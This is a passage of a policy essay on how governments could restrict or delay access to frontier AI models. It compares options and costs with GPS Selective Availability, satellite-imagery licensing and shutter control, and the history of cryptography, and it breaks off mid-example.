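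Shareholders would have trouble forcing the company to release a model it considered unsafe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. After the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". But investors could still refuse to buy the next issue of shares.

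### OpenAI's computing plans and public budgets

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on computing through 2030. Assuming that this covers the five years from 2026 to 2030 and that spending is equal in each, the yearly cost is

$856 billion / 5 = about $171 billion.

If the period starts in 2027, it is $214 billion. Actual spending would probably start lower and end higher.

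| Public spending | Approximate size | OpenAI's $171 billion a year in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US national defence, fiscal year 2026 | $1 trillion a year | 17% |
| The Pentagon's mid-2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each, $800 million in all | More than 200 times the combined maximum |
| Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation | $35 billion in total | Nearly five Manhattan Projects every year |

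These comparisons overstate what a secret project would need, because OpenAI's figure includes inference for the public. Anthropic devoted about two-thirds of its computing spending to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's share were the same, a project without public customers would cost around $113 billion a year. That is still 11% of the defence budget for one company's computing, excluding staff and stronger security.

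*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the market for AI into enterprises, consumers, governments and internal use, in which a company profits indirectly from its own models. A secret model would lose the consumers and most of the enterprises. The paper predicts that government and enterprise buyers will care more about security than consumers do, so the remaining customers would want better protection and might pay for it. It raises more concerns about internal use, which outsiders can't easily monitor, and recommends requiring companies to tell the government about the most serious risks.

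### Full payment by the state

The government could afford to fund a frontier laboratory's research at 2026 prices. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on computing for training, research and internal use, or a little over 1% of the defence budget. State funding would also make classification legally simpler, because weights produced for the government meet the ownership test.

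The cost is hard to cover because it grows so quickly. Anthropic spent more on computing in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its largest contracts suggest the cost will be several times higher within a few years. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, while cloud contracts run for seven to ten years. Congress could guarantee the payments in advance, as governments do for some warships, but it might then have to pay for chips that became obsolete before the contract ended.

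A company also learns continuously from its customers whether a better model is worth its price. Officials would have to judge that without a market, and the people best able to advise them would be the researchers asking for the money.

### Early access for the state and a later model for the public

A cheaper option is for the government to pay for exclusive use of each model for some months before the public gets it. The government did something comparable with the CFM56 jet engine, whose core came from a military programme it had paid for. Under the voluntary framework of 2026, agencies can already examine a model for up to 30 days, so the government would be paying for a longer delay.

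Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of the price. If it had always released its models three months later, and its revenue had run three months behind as a result, it would have earned the second quarter's $11.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of $16.96 billion, a loss of $5.4 billion. To leave Anthropic the same amount for research, the government would have had to pay 66 cents for each lost dollar, or about $3.6 billion that quarter and $14 billion a year. That is at least ten times what Anthropic earns from government contracts, but under 1.5% of the defence budget.

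The actual loss could be smaller, because some of the growth came from new customers and extra computing capacity and would have happened with older models too. It could also be much larger if competitors didn't have to wait. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a three-month delay would leave the company selling a model only slightly better than what anyone can download. CNAS notes that nobody knows how much of the market will settle for "good enough" AI. The government would have to impose the same delay on every American company with a comparable model and compensate each of them. Compensating three companies the size of Anthropic would cost about $43 billion a year.

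Even so, this is the cheapest option if the delay is short. A year's delay would cost far more, because Chinese and open-weight models would probably be better than the American product by then.

### High prices for a few vetted companies

Anthropic already gets much of its revenue from a few customers. The five largest supplied about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each, and about 250 customers spent at least $10 million in a year. A hundred vetted organisations, roughly the number that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, could cover $12 billion of research computing by paying $120 million each.

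But they would each have to pay more than $1 billion to cover the $103 billion a year that Anthropic's largest contracts will cost. Few organisations could justify that unless they could build the model into products for their own customers. Anthropic hasn't named its top five customers, but if some of them sell coding tools based on Claude, they would lose most of their reason to pay once only vetted staff could use the model.

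High prices would also exclude many of the people who most need a strong model for defence. A bank can pay $120 million to find flaws in its software, but a hospital or a group of volunteers maintaining open-source code can't. The government could buy access for them, which would put part of the cost back on the taxpayer. The option seems best suited to a specialised model, such as one for drug design, whose buyers can earn large sums from each result.

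### One government project instead of several companies

Some argue that a single national project would be cheaper than today's competition, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pay separately for much the same experiments. The argument has some merit. If three companies each spend T on training and research and S on serving users, they spend 3T + 3S in total. A merged project that needed only one research programme but served the same people would spend T + 3S. If each company divided its spending roughly as Anthropic does, with T = 66 and S = 34, the total would fall from 300 to 168, a saving of 44%. If the merged project needed twice as much research as any one company, it would still save 22%.

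But taxpayers pay almost none of the 300 now. If the project couldn't sell its model, it would spend nothing on serving the public and its total cost would fall to 66, but taxpayers would pay all of it. A national project could therefore cost the country much less overall while costing the government far more.

The calculation also treats the other companies' research as pure duplication, but some of it is insurance against failed training runs. Anthropic tells investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". If each run had a 20% chance of failing, the chance that three independent projects would all fail would be less than 1%. Companies that use similar methods are not fully independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Competition also pushes prices down. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and OpenAI has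 lowered the prices of its cheaper models. A project without rivals would have less reason to find such savings.

Merging the companies wouldn't cancel their contracts. The government would have to take over hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, negotiate its way out of them, or let the companies default on loans from banks and pension funds. CNAS also warns that a single AI supplier could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. Officials who had already paid for the country's only frontier laboratory would find it hard to refuse it more money.

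## GPS: one set of satellites, two qualities of signal

The US military operates the taxpayer-funded Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast an open signal for anyone with a receiver and an encrypted one for military users. From 1990 to 2000, the Pentagon deliberately made the open signal less accurate so that enemies would find it less useful for guiding weapons. It then stopped doing this but kept the encryption on the military signal.

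### A public code and an encrypted one

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A radio signal travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a receiver can calculate its distance from a satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. It needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and correct its cheap clock. Receivers don't transmit anything, so the system can serve any number of people, and the operator can't tell who they are.

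A receiver times the signal by generating a copy of the satellite's code and shifting the copy until the two match. The government publishes the public code, so any manufacturer can build a receiver for it. The government encrypts the military code, so a receiver can't generate the copy without the right key.

The designers expected the military code to be accurate to 10 metres and the public code to 100. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon first chose 500 metres, then changed it to 100 metres in June 1983. This meant that about 95% of the positions from a civilian receiver would be within 100 metres of the true one.

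In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its territory. President Reagan then promised to open GPS to civilians of all countries once it was working, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House.

The Pentagon enforced the 100-metre limit through a feature called Selective Availability, which it switched on in March 1990. The feature slightly varied the satellites' clocks and could also add errors to the orbital data they broadcast. A clock error of 100 nanoseconds changes a measured distance by 30 metres. Military receivers used their keys to remove both kinds of error.

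### Differential correction

A civilian receiver could measure the error in a satellite's signal only if the receiver's precise location was already known. For example, if surveyors have established the exact position of a station beside a harbour, the station can calculate its true distance from a satellite, say 20,200,000 metres. If it measures 20,200,040 metres, the error is 40 metres. The station repeats this for every satellite in view and broadcasts the errors by radio, and a nearby ship subtracts them from its own measurements.

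| Satellite | Error measured at the station | Error in the ship's measurement | Ship's error after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 m | +42 m | +2 m |
| B | −25 m | −26 m | −1 m |
| C | +12 m | +15 m | +3 m |
| D | −33 m | −31 m | +2 m |

The ship's crew don't know the errors in their own measurements, because they don't know their true position, but they need only the station's figures to reduce those errors. The remaining error of a few metres comes from sources that the ship and the station don't share, such as electronic noise in each receiver and reflections from nearby buildings.

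Engineers call this differential correction. It works because a satellite clock error changes every receiver's measurement by the same amount at the same moment. The effect of false orbit data varies from place to place, so a single station's corrections become less accurate farther away, though a network of stations can allow for this. Corrections also go out of date. If the error changes by half a metre a second, a ten-second-old correction will be wrong by 5 metres. The Pentagon could have made the error change faster, but the stations could then have broadcast more often.

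The US Coast Guard was building a service of this kind to remove the error that the Pentagon was deliberately adding to the signal. Ships needed an accuracy of 8 to 20 metres to approach a harbour safely, and the Coast Guard planned to provide 10 metres or better in US coastal waters from 1996. Other providers already offered corrections in most of the populated world, with accuracy approaching 1 metre.

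The Pentagon argued that enemies were more likely to use the plain public signal, which required less skill, and that US forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council disagreed, pointing out that an enemy could install a small station in less than an hour and send the corrections in short, weak bursts that would be hard to detect. Anyone who could operate GPS-guided weapons could probably do this too. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, gave the public a signal with no deliberate error.

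The error may also have given little protection against an enemy who did use the plain signal. An accuracy of 100 metres is enough to attack a city with chemical weapons. Pace and colleagues calculated that GPS could make missiles such as the Scud 20% to 25% more accurate, and that the degraded signal already provided most of that improvement. They considered the improvement too small to matter. They were more worried about cruise missiles, but thought air defences would do more to stop them than any policy on GPS.

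### American troops with civilian receivers

The US military didn't have enough of its own receivers for the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, so it bought about 13,000 civilian ones from Trimble and Magellan. Close to 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial. Soldiers taped some to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels.

These receivers had no keys, so the deliberate error affected American troops too, and the government switched it off for the war. The system could add or remove the error only worldwide, so any Iraqi soldier with a civilian receiver could also use the better signal. The government switched the error off again during the first operations in Haiti in 1994.

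A supporter of the policy would be only partly right to say that the shortage was temporary and that a better-equipped army could have left the error on. Pace and colleagues did advise the Pentagon to rely less on civilian receivers, but the military had good reasons to use commercial technology. Civilian demand was making receivers smaller and cheaper, and the army's next lightweight receiver benefited from research that companies had done for civilian customers.

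### How the government gave up the deliberate error

The two studies from 1995 gave different advice. The National Research Council called the policy "a strategy that ultimately will fail" and wanted the government to set the error to zero at once, then disable the feature after three years. Pace and colleagues found no compelling economic or security reason either to keep the error on in peacetime or to turn it off. They wanted to keep it as a wartime option and make any change only after consulting allies and developing ways to jam the signal. The Pentagon's supporters had warned that once civilians depended on the better signal, it would be politically difficult to bring the error back.

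They also disagreed about how much the error was costing business. The National Research Council cited a consultant's forecast that the market for GPS equipment would reach $64 billion by 2004 without the error and $42 billion with it. Pace and colleagues thought buyers cared much more about falling prices than accuracy. The forecast was a single analysis of a young market, so their caution seems reasonable.

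Congress voted to ban the error after 1 May 1996 unless the military produced a plan to deny GPS to hostile forces by other means. UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* reproduces the provision. In March 1996 the Clinton administration announced in its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* that it intended to end the error within ten years, with annual reviews from 2000. The delay was meant to give the armed forces time to prepare.

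President Clinton ended the degradation in the first year of those reviews, just after midnight on 2 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he said the change would help transport safety, science and commerce. He also said that, according to threat assessments, it would have a minimal effect on national security, and that the military had shown it could block GPS in a single region.

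The errors disappeared within a minute or two, and nobody needed a new receiver. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95% of positions at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, were within 45 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. The station corrected for atmospheric delays that affect ordinary receivers. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gives a more cautious official prediction for civilian users, an improvement from 100 metres to 20.

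The government said it had no intention of using the error again, but it kept the ability to do so in its plans for the next generation of satellites, GPS III. In 2007 a government advisory board thought this was causing international mistrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. In September of that year the government decided to buy the satellites without that ability, which gave foreign users a much stronger assurance than a promise that a later president could break.

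### What the public signal was worth

The best-known estimate of the economic benefits covers GPS as a whole. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) drew on the views of nearly 200 experts, surveys of professional surveyors and smartphone users, economic models, and national statistics. It counted higher productivity, better products, personal enjoyment, and effects on health and the environment.

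According to a commentary by RNTF, the study compared the actual economy with one in which GPS had never existed but other technologies, such as the radio navigation system Loran, had kept improving. For example, if GPS saves a shipping company $10 million and an improved Loran would have saved it $4 million, the benefit of GPS is $6 million.

On this basis, GPS was worth $1.4 trillion to ten US industries between the 1980s and the study's publication, about 90% of it after 2010, according to RTI International's *New Report Reveals Economic Benefits from Private Sector Use of GPS*. Leveson (2019) noted that the estimate implicitly includes benefits from other countries' navigation satellites. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the total depended on removing the deliberate error. Even if the more accurate signal accounted for only 1%, that would be $14 billion, roughly comparable to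 the more than $10 billion the Pentagon had spent developing and deploying GPS by 1995.

### Encrypted receivers and local jamming

The government never opened the military signal to the public. A military receiver contains a tamper-resistant security module that uses cryptography from the National Security Agency, and in the 1990s staff had to distribute the keys by hand. Encryption also makes it extremely difficult for an enemy to broadcast a fake military signal that would send an aircraft or missile off course.

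This protection made receivers more expensive, and the military needed an organisation to manage the keys. But differential correction didn't defeat it, because knowing the error in the public signal doesn't reveal the key to the military signal. The public record doesn't show whether an enemy ever obtained a working key, and the Pentagon would have good reason not to announce such a loss.

US forces switched to local jamming to deny GPS to an enemy. A jammer broadcasts noise on the public frequency over a battlefield, while US forces use the military signal on a second frequency. Enemy receivers lose the public signal completely, so differential corrections no longer help them. People elsewhere still have normal service.

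In 1995, jamming the public signal could also have hindered American troops, because military receivers normally found that signal first and used it to find the encrypted one. The National Research Council recommended receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly. Jamming also cuts off civilians within range, but it affects far fewer of them than a worldwide error in the public signal would.

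### Replaceable keys and permanent secrets

GPS resembles a model sold with two sets of safeguards, because one expensive system serves both ordinary and trusted users. A company could also copy Selective Availability by deliberately making its public answers worse. Customers couldn't subtract the errors as ships do, since knowing the mistake in one answer would help them little in correcting the next. But they could get around the degradation in subjects where answers are easy to check. If a degraded model writes a working program 30% of the time, someone who makes five independent attempts and tests each has an 83% chance of getting at least one that works. Programming and hacking would therefore be among the hardest skills to protect this way.

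Unlike the operator of GPS, the company can refuse or limit service to some people without affecting everyone, because every customer of a hosted model needs an account. Fake accounts and resellers make this less reliable.

GPS is less useful as a guide to who should pay. Pace and colleagues thought that charging for the public signal would be difficult or impossible, since anyone with a receiver could pick it up, so taxpayers covered the cost. The $10 billion was spread over two decades, while Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, though the two figures are in the prices of different periods.

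The most important difference is that the military can make a stolen GPS key useless. A key works only while the satellites broadcast a signal that it can unlock. If an enemy captures a receiver and extracts its key, the military can issue new keys to its own forces and stop using the old one. If it changed keys every 28 days, for example, a key stolen on a random day would work for another 14 days on average. The military could shorten that by changing the key as soon as it discovered the theft.

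A stolen copy of a model's weights works without any further signal from the developer, so the developer can't switch it off or block it locally, as jamming does with GPS. Encrypting the weights helps only until someone copies them in decrypted form. After that, changing the encryption key has no effect on the stolen copy.

Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, perhaps within months. But the developer can't speed this up by issuing a new key. It has to train a better model, and even then the stolen one can still do everything it could do when it was stolen.

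The GPS approach would therefore work better for controlling access to a model than for protecting its weights. For example, a government could classify the credentials that let approved users turn off a model's filters, and the company could replace those credentials after a leak while the public continued to use the filtered version. The company would still have to prevent anyone from copying the weights.

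## Commercial satellite imagery: licences, resolution caps and shutter control

Unlike the GPS satellites, which the US government owns, many of the satellites that photograph the ground belong to private companies. To keep those pictures from an enemy, officials have to restrict what the companies sell, as they do with AI models. They have tried licences, limits on detail, an exclusive purchase and informal requests.

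### How a company gets a licence

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a US company needs a licence to operate a private imaging satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. It must first determine in writing that the company will comply with the law, the regulations and the country's international obligations. The Office of Space Commerce, which handles licensing within NOAA, says officials have 60 days from receiving a complete application to issue a licence. Officials can also demand records, impose penalties and ask a court to suspend a company that breaks the terms of its licence.

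The Act didn't settle how detailed the images could be. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that favoured licences for satellites whose images would be no better than those available, or soon to be available, on the world market. In return, companies had to accept shutter control, the government's power to limit what they photographed or sold when national security was at risk.

A licence of this kind restricts the pictures without classifying the satellite's design. Customers never get the satellite, just as customers of a hosted model never get its weights.

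### What a picture shows at each resolution

Satellite companies usually describe the detail in an image by its ground sample distance, which New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026) defines as the amount of ground that each pixel represents. In an image with a resolution of 1 metre, each pixel covers a square of ground 1 metre on each side. An object with area A therefore covers about

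N = A / r²

pixels at resolution r, so halving r gives four times as many pixels. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has an area of about 8 square metres.

| Resolution | Pixels covering the car | What an analyst could probably recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 8 | Buildings, runways and large aircraft, with the car as a small smudge |
| 50 centimetres | 32 | The difference between a car and a lorry, and many aircraft types by their outline |
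| 25 centimetres | 130 | The shape of a vehicle, such as the open back of a pickup, with a person as two or three pixels |

The last column is only a rough guide, because haze, shadows and the analyst's experience also matter. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret than photographs of the same resolution.

### From fixed caps to foreign availability

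In 1996, Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which barred US companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA set the limit at 2 metres. It relaxed this to 0.4 metres in 2020, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered better images, according to KeepTrack's *Planet Labs Blackout*. A car covers about 2 pixels at the old limit and 50 at the new one.

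For the rest of the world, US companies could sell images with a resolution no finer than 50 centimetres until June 2014. The Commerce Department then lowered the limit to 25 centimetres at the request of DigitalGlobe, which was about to launch a satellite with a resolution of about 31 centimetres.

In 2019 NOAA proposed new rules that would have sorted satellites by the risk they posed. The Pentagon was particularly worried about radar satellites that could track targets on the ground. The draft would have limited the resolution of radar images to 25 centimetres and banned companies from sending radar data outside the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020).

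Companies objected, and NOAA dropped the risk categories. Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA’s Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020) explains that the rules instead depend on whether a buyer can already get similar data elsewhere. NOAA published the final rules in May 2020 in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, and they took effect that July.

A satellite is in Tier 1 if sellers without a NOAA licence, such as foreign companies, already offer substantially the same data. It is in Tier 2 if only other US licence holders do, and in Tier 3 if nobody does. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) compares "unenhanced" data, meaning data as the satellite collects it, before any improvement by software. When foreign satellites get better, NOAA can move an American one to a lower tier, and the company then has to meet only that tier's conditions.

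The reasoning is that a resolution cap stops protecting a military base once customers can buy the same picture abroad, and after that it mostly costs American companies sales. According to SatNews (2026), regulators are still trying to deal with this problem.

The 2020 rules also ended most caps on resolution and barred officials from adding conditions after issuing a licence, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. Anthropic had no such protection when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch.

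Temporary conditions on a Tier 3 satellite could last up to three years, to give the government time to find other ways of protecting itself. Spatial Source's *NOAA removes restrictive EO licence conditions* explains that only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state could request an extension, and had to do so personally. In early 2023, 23 companies had satellites in this tier, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. On 19 July 2023, 39 temporary conditions expired, including some on radar imaging and on how often a satellite could photograph the same place.

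NOAA still restricted imaging of "less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface", according to ExecutiveGov. One per cent is about 5 million square kilometres, or three times the area of Iran, so even a fraction of that could include many military bases.

Foreign companies have since passed the limit in the 2019 draft. The Emirati company Space42 operates five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and in November 2026 the Finnish company Iceye announced one designed for 11 centimetres (Jewett 2026, *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). If the draft had become law, American radar companies would not be allowed to sell images as sharp as those Iceye plans to offer.

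### Shutter control and the Ikonos purchase

CJR's *Blind Spots* (May 2026), an article on restrictions during the Iran war, says the US government has never formally used shutter control. Later reports of those restrictions also describe requests to companies, not formal orders.

One reason may be that nobody knows how a court would respond. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* says that news organisations considered the power a prior restraint on publishing, and that an association of broadcast journalists promised to challenge its first use. CJR argues that the government is largely protected from such a challenge because the order would go to a satellite company, not a publisher. No court has ruled on the question because no order has been issued.

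During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of the war zone instead of ordering its owner, Space Imaging, to stop selling them. The war had seemed a likely first case for shutter control, because Ikonos, launched in 1999, could photograph the country at 1-metre resolution and Space Imaging was the only US company selling such detailed images.

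The contract began on 7 October, the day the bombing started, according to *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone* (Lumpkin, 2001). Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* gives the price as $1,912,500 a month. AFCEA reported that the agency also paid $20 per square kilometre of imagery it received. At that rate, one set of images covering all of Afghanistan would have cost about $13 million, much more than a month of exclusive rights.

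In November the agency extended the contract by 30 days and said it would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002, according to UPI (2001). Two 30-day periods at the monthly price come to about $3.8 million. The images stayed private for at least 90 days after the contract began.

The purchase, a method UPI called "checkbook shutter control", brought Space Imaging money it needed and let the Pentagon get useful pictures and avoid a lawsuit. The public could not get the pictures and had no official order to challenge.

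It worked because there was only one satellite to buy images from. A government trying the same thing now would have to pay every company with a good view of the war zone, including foreign ones that might refuse. The American company Planet Labs alone has more than 200 satellites. A single company that didn't agree could supply the enemy and charge more because its competitors had stopped selling.

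### Ukraine's loss of access in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the US temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images. The US government had bought these images and shared them through its own service, so it could suspend access without invoking shutter control or telling any company to stop taking pictures.

In May 2024 Ukraine had itself announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because Russia could use them. A country at war may want its allies to see its territory in detail and its enemy to see nothing, but a licence that sets the same resolution for every customer can't achieve both.

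The suspension also gave customers who lost access good reason to pay for systems that the US government could not switch off. CJR reports that Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, then saw more interest from governments that wanted satellites and data under their own control.

### Images of the Iran war in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Within days, newspapers were using commercial images to examine the damage to American bases and a strike on an elementary school that killed 175 people. On 6 March Planet announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf and nearby areas for four days. It then extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran.

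Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but that no government had required the delay. "It is Planet's decision," a spokesperson said, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April the company told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold images of the area indefinitely. Planet complied and extended the restriction back to 9 March. It would release images case by case if they were urgently needed or in the public interest.

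| Date and place | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001, Afghanistan | Exclusive purchase of Ikonos images | The Pentagon's mapping agency, by contract with Space Imaging |
| From October 2023, Gaza | Delays and limits on images | Planet and Maxar |
| May 2024, Ukraine | Limits on who could get images | Ukraine, by agreement with unnamed companies |
| March 2025, Ukraine | Loss of images bought by the US government | The Trump administration |
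| March 2026, Iran and the Gulf | Delays of four days, then two weeks | Planet, by its own account |
| March 2026, parts of the Middle East | Limits on who could order or buy images | Vantor, by its own account |
| April 2026, Iran and the wider region | Indefinite hold | Planet, at the US government's request |

In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images showing damage at nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. LB.ua's *BBC* (2026) reported that the limits on imagery of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza remained. In November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

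Officials said they feared that Iran would use the images to attack American troops. That concern is serious, but a short delay deals with much of it, because a two-week-old picture of a ship or a mobile missile launcher is nearly useless for aiming at it. An enemy can find the position of a fixed target, such as a hangar, in images from before the war. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that the indefinite hold probably had more to do with embarrassment.

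Lair was guessing about the motive. An indefinite hold has some military value, because an attacker also wants to know which buildings it has destroyed and which the defenders have repaired. This reason applies to American bases in the Gulf but is much weaker for Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help people assess harm to civilians, as Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) points out.

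According to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*, leaked military documents show that Iran bought a Chinese imaging satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch American bases, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026, the United States sanctioned four entities, including the satellite's maker, Chang Guang. China's foreign ministry denied that its commercial satellites were linked to the Iranian strikes. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company.

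Iran's state-affiliated media published satellite images of the damage to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post used 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against images from Copernicus, a public European programme. The Post counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. The hold therefore failed to keep the damage secret, but it made assessing it slower and less certain, because the sharpest Copernicus images have a resolution of only 10 metres. A warehouse measuring 50 by 20 metres covers about ten pixels, which may be enough to show that the building is gone but not what kind of weapon hit it.

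### How the government gained influence as a customer

The US government gave up most of its formal caps between 2014 and 2023, yet in 2026 it used its influence as a customer to obtain a blackout covering a larger area than any before it. The researcher Ollie Ballinger told Internazionale (*Se si spengono i satelliti*, 2026) that imagery companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer.

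This dependence developed over many years. After the Afghan purchase, the mapping agency gave Space Imaging a contract worth at least $120 million over three years and up to $500 million over five, according to SpaceNews. Defence and intelligence work is now the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, up more than 50% in 2025.

A simple calculation shows why a company might agree to a request that it could legally refuse. Suppose that government contracts supply a share g of its revenue and that complying would cost it a share c. If refusing would raise the chance of losing the contracts by p, the company loses less by complying when

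p × g > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 60% and c is 3%. The company should then comply if it thinks refusing adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk. A company can make this calculation even if officials haven't threatened anyone.

Vantor is a partial exception. It said it had received no explicit request and was applying its own long-standing policies. Those policies let it restrict images wherever American or allied forces are operating, so the US government, its largest customer, may not have needed to ask.

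Voluntary holds give the public less protection than the licensing rules do. Under the 2020 rules, a formal restriction has to cover the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, but a voluntary hold has no such limit. It also leaves nobody clearly responsible, because the government and the company can each attribute the decision to the other. Abdel-Ghani reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate imagery companies with government contracts. Such a plan could make the government's influence more open, but also make the restrictions harder for companies to refuse.

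*Eyes Wide Open*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends that the US government buy more commercial imagery and keep the rules that let American companies sell world-leading images. This would help the industry compete, but the added purchases would also make companies more dependent on the government, which asked for the blackout.

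Washington also has some influence over foreign sellers. Kelevitch writes that by July, European export controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. Gulf states that want their own satellites still depend on other countries to build or launch them. Foreign availability therefore depends partly on politics, since an ally with an equivalent satellite may agree not to sell its pictures, while China is much less likely to agree.

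### Applying the imagery rules to AI models

If the government licensed AI models by foreign availability, the best American model would start in Tier 3 because nobody else sold anything as good. If open-weight models caught up four months later, it would fall to Tier 1. A 60-day licence review that began when the model was ready would take up half of that four-month lead, and the three-year limit on temporary conditions would be nine times as long as the lead.

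Officials would also have trouble deciding when a foreign model had caught up. They can compare satellites by resolution and by how often they pass overhead. A foreign model might equal an American one at ordinary programming but be much worse at finding software flaws, and the test results could depend on how long each model was allowed to work. The Israel limit shows that regulators can be slow to accept that foreign products have improved. With a model, a delay of even a few months would keep the restriction in place after it had stopped serving its purpose.

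Selling a model can also help a foreign model catch up through distillation, whereas buying satellite pictures doesn't enable a customer to build the satellite. A company could therefore sell its model, lose its lead partly because of those sales, and then qualify for lighter rules. A regulator who wanted the lead to last would have to restrict access before a foreign equivalent existed, when the company has the most to earn.

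Shutter control has a closer equivalent in AI. A filter on hacking requests leaves most of a model's other uses on sale, much as a ban on images of one war zone leaves images of the rest of the world on sale. The rule limiting shutter control to the smallest area and shortest period would translate into narrow filters with an end date. But a picture of a moving ship soon becomes useless to an attacker, whereas a model that can find flaws in today's software could still find them in a year if nobody had fixed them.

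Buying exclusive rights would be far more expensive than in 2001. The Ikonos price was about $23 million a year, while compensating Anthropic for a three-month delay on every model could cost around $14 billion, about 600 times as much. Inflation since then explains very little of the difference. Anthropic would be giving up its newest product everywhere, whereas Space Imaging gave up sales of images from only one region.

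The government would also have less influence as a customer over AI companies than over satellite imagery companies. Government contracts bring in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company would lose more by agreeing to a request that cost it 3% of sales than by losing all of those contracts. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 looks more like Planet's response in April, though it came two weeks after the order against Anthropic. To have the same influence over AI companies without threats, a government would have to buy much more from them.

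The government also had better satellites of its own, which it kept classified while it licensed less capable commercial ones. This let it relax the resolution caps on commercial imagery without giving up its advantage. In AI, companies have the strongest models, and agencies mostly use versions of what those companies sell.

Foreign availability would be a stronger argument against restricting models than against restricting images if the foreign model were open-weight. A Chinese satellite company can choose its customers, and the United States can punish it for selling to Iran. Neither China nor the United States can withdraw published weights, so restricting an American model of equal ability would mainly affect its paying customers.

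## Cryptography: from state secret to ordinary product

Cryptography is the mathematics of making messages unreadable to anyone without the right key. Governments found it harder to restrict than satellite pictures because much of what they wanted to keep secret was ideas, which other people could discover independently. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did most of the serious research. By 2003, the US government had approved a cipher designed by two Belgian academics for its top-secret files.

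### Secret discoveries that outsiders made again

In older ciphers the sender and receiver share one key, which they have to exchange safely beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that they could do without this exchange. A receiver could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep secret a different one for decrypting them. Ellis had no practical way to do it, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

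Cocks relied on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while working out which primes produced a large number is very hard. In a toy version of the method as people use it now, the receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates

4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33,

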